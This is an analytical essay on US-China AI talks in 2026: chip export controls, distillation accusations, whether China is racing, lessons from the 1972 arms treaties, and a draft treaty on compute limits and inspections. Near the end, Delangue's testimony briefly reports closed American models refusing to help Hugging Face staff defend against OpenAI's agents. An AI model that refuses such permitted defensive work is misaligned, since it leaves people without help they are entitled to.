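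Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries' data centres, and in mid-November the US Commerce Department moved to stop them. Its new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for American-owned buyers, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Bessent's Treasury was therefore tightening the chip controls while leading the AI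 talks.

The rule could slow Chinese development more than anything in the dialogue. Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, usually makes a major release every six months. It expects to need 12 months or more for each one if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But the rule would slow only one side, and a rival that falls behind may take more risks to catch up.

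The other dispute is about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. On 8 September, 12 days before the dialogue's first session, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of using it to extract capabilities from American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also reports that Anthropic separately accused seven Chinese laboratories of campaigns against its models. According to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry called distillation a normal practice that American companies use too, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted on the accusation.

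Reuters later reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Nobody has shown how much of China's progress depends on using that output. By mid-October, Washington had not put any company on the Entity List, its main export blacklist, for copying models (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

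These disputes did not stop the talks. Both governments apparently value the dialogue enough to keep it going during a trade fight, at least while relations are otherwise friendly.

### Is China racing?

Talks could ease the competition if part of it rests on a mistaken belief that China is racing to reach superintelligence first. Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that many Americans are making this mistake. They see neither the secrecy nor the tight technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and in public China does not talk or behave as if it were in such a race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors have a commercial interest in the story.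 In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, recommended "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

The blocked H200s fit this view, since a government desperate to build superintelligence first would hardly turn away hundreds of thousands of useful chips. But Beijing may be accepting slower progress now to build its own chip industry, which would make sense in a long race. Distillation is also ambiguous evidence, since a company that is behind will try to catch up whatever its government thinks about superintelligence. A secret state programme would not show up in the public behaviour that Rendall and his colleagues describe. China appears to be competing hard in AI and chips, but there is little sign that its government is rushing to build superintelligence.

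If that is right, American officials who fear such a sprint are taking risks for a poor reason. A bare denial from a Chinese delegate would not settle the matter. Rendall and colleagues suggest that sharing safety research would signal a wish to avoid a race. This would be somewhat more convincing than a denial, because it takes researchers' time and gives a rival results it can use. Correcting the mistake soon is also better, because China may start racing if it concludes that the United States already is.

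Talks also create working relationships that a later agreement would need. This is one reason Peter Barnett, in *The Closing Window*, wants the two governments to exchange information about AI development. Officials who have spent two years working out a shared definition of an incident would have a head start on defining a violation of that agreement.

Finally, talks can give political cover to a leader who wants restraint. A president who slowed American companies alone would be accused of handing the lead to China. The accusation would have some merit, since Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. A mutual arrangement would answer it. Trump's conduct in September hints at how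 this might work. The day after he said he would leave AI exactly where it was, the White House announced the incident channel, which he could present as a deal with Xi rather than a new regulation.

### Why better understanding might not be enough

Correcting mistakes would not stop each government from wanting to be ahead. Bessent's argument that a lead is the best defence leaves little room for compromise. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a subtler version of the argument, writing that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make its AI safe and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might not wait quietly while the United States did this, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in using a lead this way. Their second point is stronger, because a lead makes AI safer only if the leader is willing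 to give some of it up.

A president would also have to hold competing American laboratories to any promise. Barnett expects companies to lobby against restraint, as they already do against regulation, and notes that their leaders tend to be the people who believe most in the benefits of advanced AI. The longer governments wait, the more businesses and voters will depend on the technology.

Washington and Beijing will also find it harder to keep chips out of their talks on AI safety. They have largely managed to so far, and the US trade representative said the May summit did not cover chip controls at all. But inspectors would count chips under any serious limit on AI. If negotiators began discussing limits, China would almost certainly ask for access to American chips in return. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of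 denial of technology", and Beijing could easily make the same point.

A government could also use a dialogue as a substitute for action, pointing to it whenever someone asks for rules. There is little evidence that this has happened in Washington, because Trump opposed new guardrails before the dialogue existed. Britain is a clearer example, since it has put an international agreement ahead of its own AI bill.

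### What the 1972 arms agreements restrained

The United States and the Soviet Union faced most of these problems in their first talks on limiting strategic weapons, which began in 1969. On 26 May 1972, President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences in the United States and the Soviet Union. The two countries reasoned that if one could shoot down incoming missiles, the other would build more of them. The treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, and in 1974 they cut this to one site. Nixon had planned up to twelve sites, but the United States finished only one, in North Dakota, and closed it within months. The limit held for thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

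The second agreement froze the number of land-based launchers for long-range missiles, at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, and capped those on submarines. It was to last five years. It did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile.

Engineers had already learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. By 1975 the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, so its 1,054 land-based launchers could carry 2,154 warheads instead of 1,054. Soviet missiles with multiple warheads followed in the mid-1970s, and the largest could carry up to ten. These weapons made a crisis more dangerous because one missile could destroy several of the enemy's in their silos, giving an advantage to whichever side fired first.

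Once neither side could add launchers, extra warheads were the obvious way to expand their arsenals. But the launcher limits are unlikely to fully explain the race to add warheads, since the Americans deployed their first multiple-warhead missiles in 1970, before the limits took effect.

The negotiators had discussed a ban in 1970, but each side proposed terms that favored it. The Americans had already tested such missiles and wanted to ban further tests, which would have kept the Soviet Union from catching up. Moscow wanted to ban production and deployment but allow tests. The Americans also insisted on inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow refused. The ban failed because each side sought an advantage over the other, even though both would probably have been safer with it.

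The talks also encouraged US officials to seek some new weapons. Nixon's officials asked Congress to pay for missile defences partly to have something to trade away. After the signing, Defence Secretary Melvin Laird said he would support the agreements only if Congress also funded new submarines and bombers.

The defence treaty is therefore the best evidence that talks can restrain competition, though it was an easy case in some ways. The technology worked badly, and the US Senate had come within one vote of blocking its deployment in 1969. Even so, the treaty gave both governments a reason to stop at one site when each might otherwise have built more in response to the other. The contacts also mattered in the long run, as later treaties capped missiles with multiple warheads and eventually reduced the number of warheads, with inspectors on each other's bases. Those reductions were not agreed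 until 1991, nineteen years after the defence treaty, which would be too long to wait for an AI agreement.

Based on this record, talks between Washington and Beijing are unlikely to slow AI development in general. They have a better chance of stopping a specific activity that both sides consider dangerous and don't need, such as testing hacking agents on networks that can reach the internet.

### What restraint would need

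The most detailed draft of a broader agreement comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. They want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. The draft is useful even to people who reject that aim, because governments that want a milder agreement would still have to solve many of the same problems.

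The draft sets a mutual limit on training, measured by the number of calculations a developer uses to produce a model. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Some well-known models of 2025 took four or five times the upper limit, so the ban would constrain developers immediately. People could keep using existing models.

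The draft makes the limit checkable by requiring any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, an older Nvidia chip, to be kept in monitored data centres. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each did 500 trillion useful calculations a second, together they would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ calculations, which is too slow to be a tempting way to cheat.

Limits on chips would weaken over time because developers keep finding more efficient methods. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, after four years the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about 18 days. As with multiple warheads, governments would limit only what they can count, and progress would continue elsewhere. The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods, but those restrictions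 would be far harder to check than limits on chips, and many scientists would object.

The draft's verification rules borrow from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which each side relied on its own satellites and other intelligence and promised not to interfere with the other's. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The draft therefore gives inspectors physical access to the chips until engineers can build reliable monitoring into them. It also protects whistleblowers and allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours.

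A serious weakness here is that an inspection needs the consensus of a council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it.

The response to cheating is the least convincing part. A government under suspicion would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Sanctions could follow, and as a last resort other countries could sabotage or bomb the data centres involved. All parties would promise in advance not to retaliate for such an attack, but it is hard to believe that either the United States or China would keep that promise. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that either would start a war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity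 that seemed harmless, though they think one might take the risk if the rival seemed about to gain a decisive advantage.

A more believable penalty is that the other country resumes its own training, if it discovers the cheating in time. But the draft leaves most chips in place to let people keep using AI, so a cheater could move fast.

### Getting there in stages

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They sketch one path to it that they call hypothetical. Its last two stages deal with making superintelligence safe, and the first four can be compared with what the United States and China had publicly done by early December 2026.

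| Stage | What the governments would do | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First transparency | Make a joint declaration, promise not to be first to attack critical infrastructure with AI, start research on verification | General statements about human control |
| Regular communication | Open secure channels, make yearly confidential disclosures about important systems, announce large training runs | An incident channel promised but not yet working |
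| First limits | Negotiate caps on training and test ways to check how chips are used | No public sign of negotiations |
| Full agreement | Apply the limits, with inspections | None |

The two governments have started on parts of the first two stages. The next steps are harder because they involve telling a rival what one's most important systems can do. In formal models, such disclosures can make close rivals more reckless unless they already expect restraint from each other. Starting with the promise on infrastructure and joint research on verification would be safer, since neither reveals who is ahead. But the promise would be hard to check, and the 2015 agreement on commercial hacking shows how such a promise can weaken over time.

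Slow progress is risky because restraint may become impossible before governments want it. Barnett lists developments that would be almost impossible to reverse, including more efficient training methods and the release of a dangerous model. Nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model, and the largest open models fit in about a terabyte, roughly the storage of a laptop. Governments would therefore have to set a limit before a dangerous model exists.

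Current chip policy would help future inspectors in some ways and hinder them in others. Licences for chips sent to Malaysia or Brazil would help Washington track them, and Barnett wants governments to know where advanced chips are. He also wants chipmaking to remain limited to a few producers, and companies to rent computing power from large data centres, where inspectors could find it. But the November rule discourages Chinese companies from renting and gives Beijing another reason to build its own chip industry. If Beijing succeeds, inspectors would have more factories to watch and more data centres inside China.

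### What the companies have proposed

Some of the clearest calls for restraint in late 2026 came from the companies competing to develop advanced AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Amodei wanted countries to start with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments and, after that, a global alert system. Roytburg reports that Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again.

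On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, raising each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. Four days later Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expected its use to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The 1972 limits on missile launchers had much the same flaw.

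The companies can't ease this competition alone. Competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back their products. A company that stayed out could take customers from those that joined, and an American agreement would not bind Moonshot or Alibaba. Companies could publish their own figures, but a rival would have no right to inspect the computers behind them.

The proposals also serve the companies' interests. Roytburg points out that a few rich companies could most easily afford extensive testing and verification. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that closed American models had refused to help his staff fight off OpenAI's agents in July, so they used an open Chinese model instead. He sees concentrated control of AI as a bigger danger than powerful AI itself. These concerns are a good reason for governments to set the limits themselves, with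 advice from people who don't sell frontier models.

The United States could start with domestic measures that do not need China's consent. Barnett recommends that governments require developers to report their models' capabilities, their incidents and their stocks of chips, and suggests that governments consider permanent inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. These measures would give American negotiators reliable information about their own side, and working inspections that they could offer to open to Chinese officials if China did the same.
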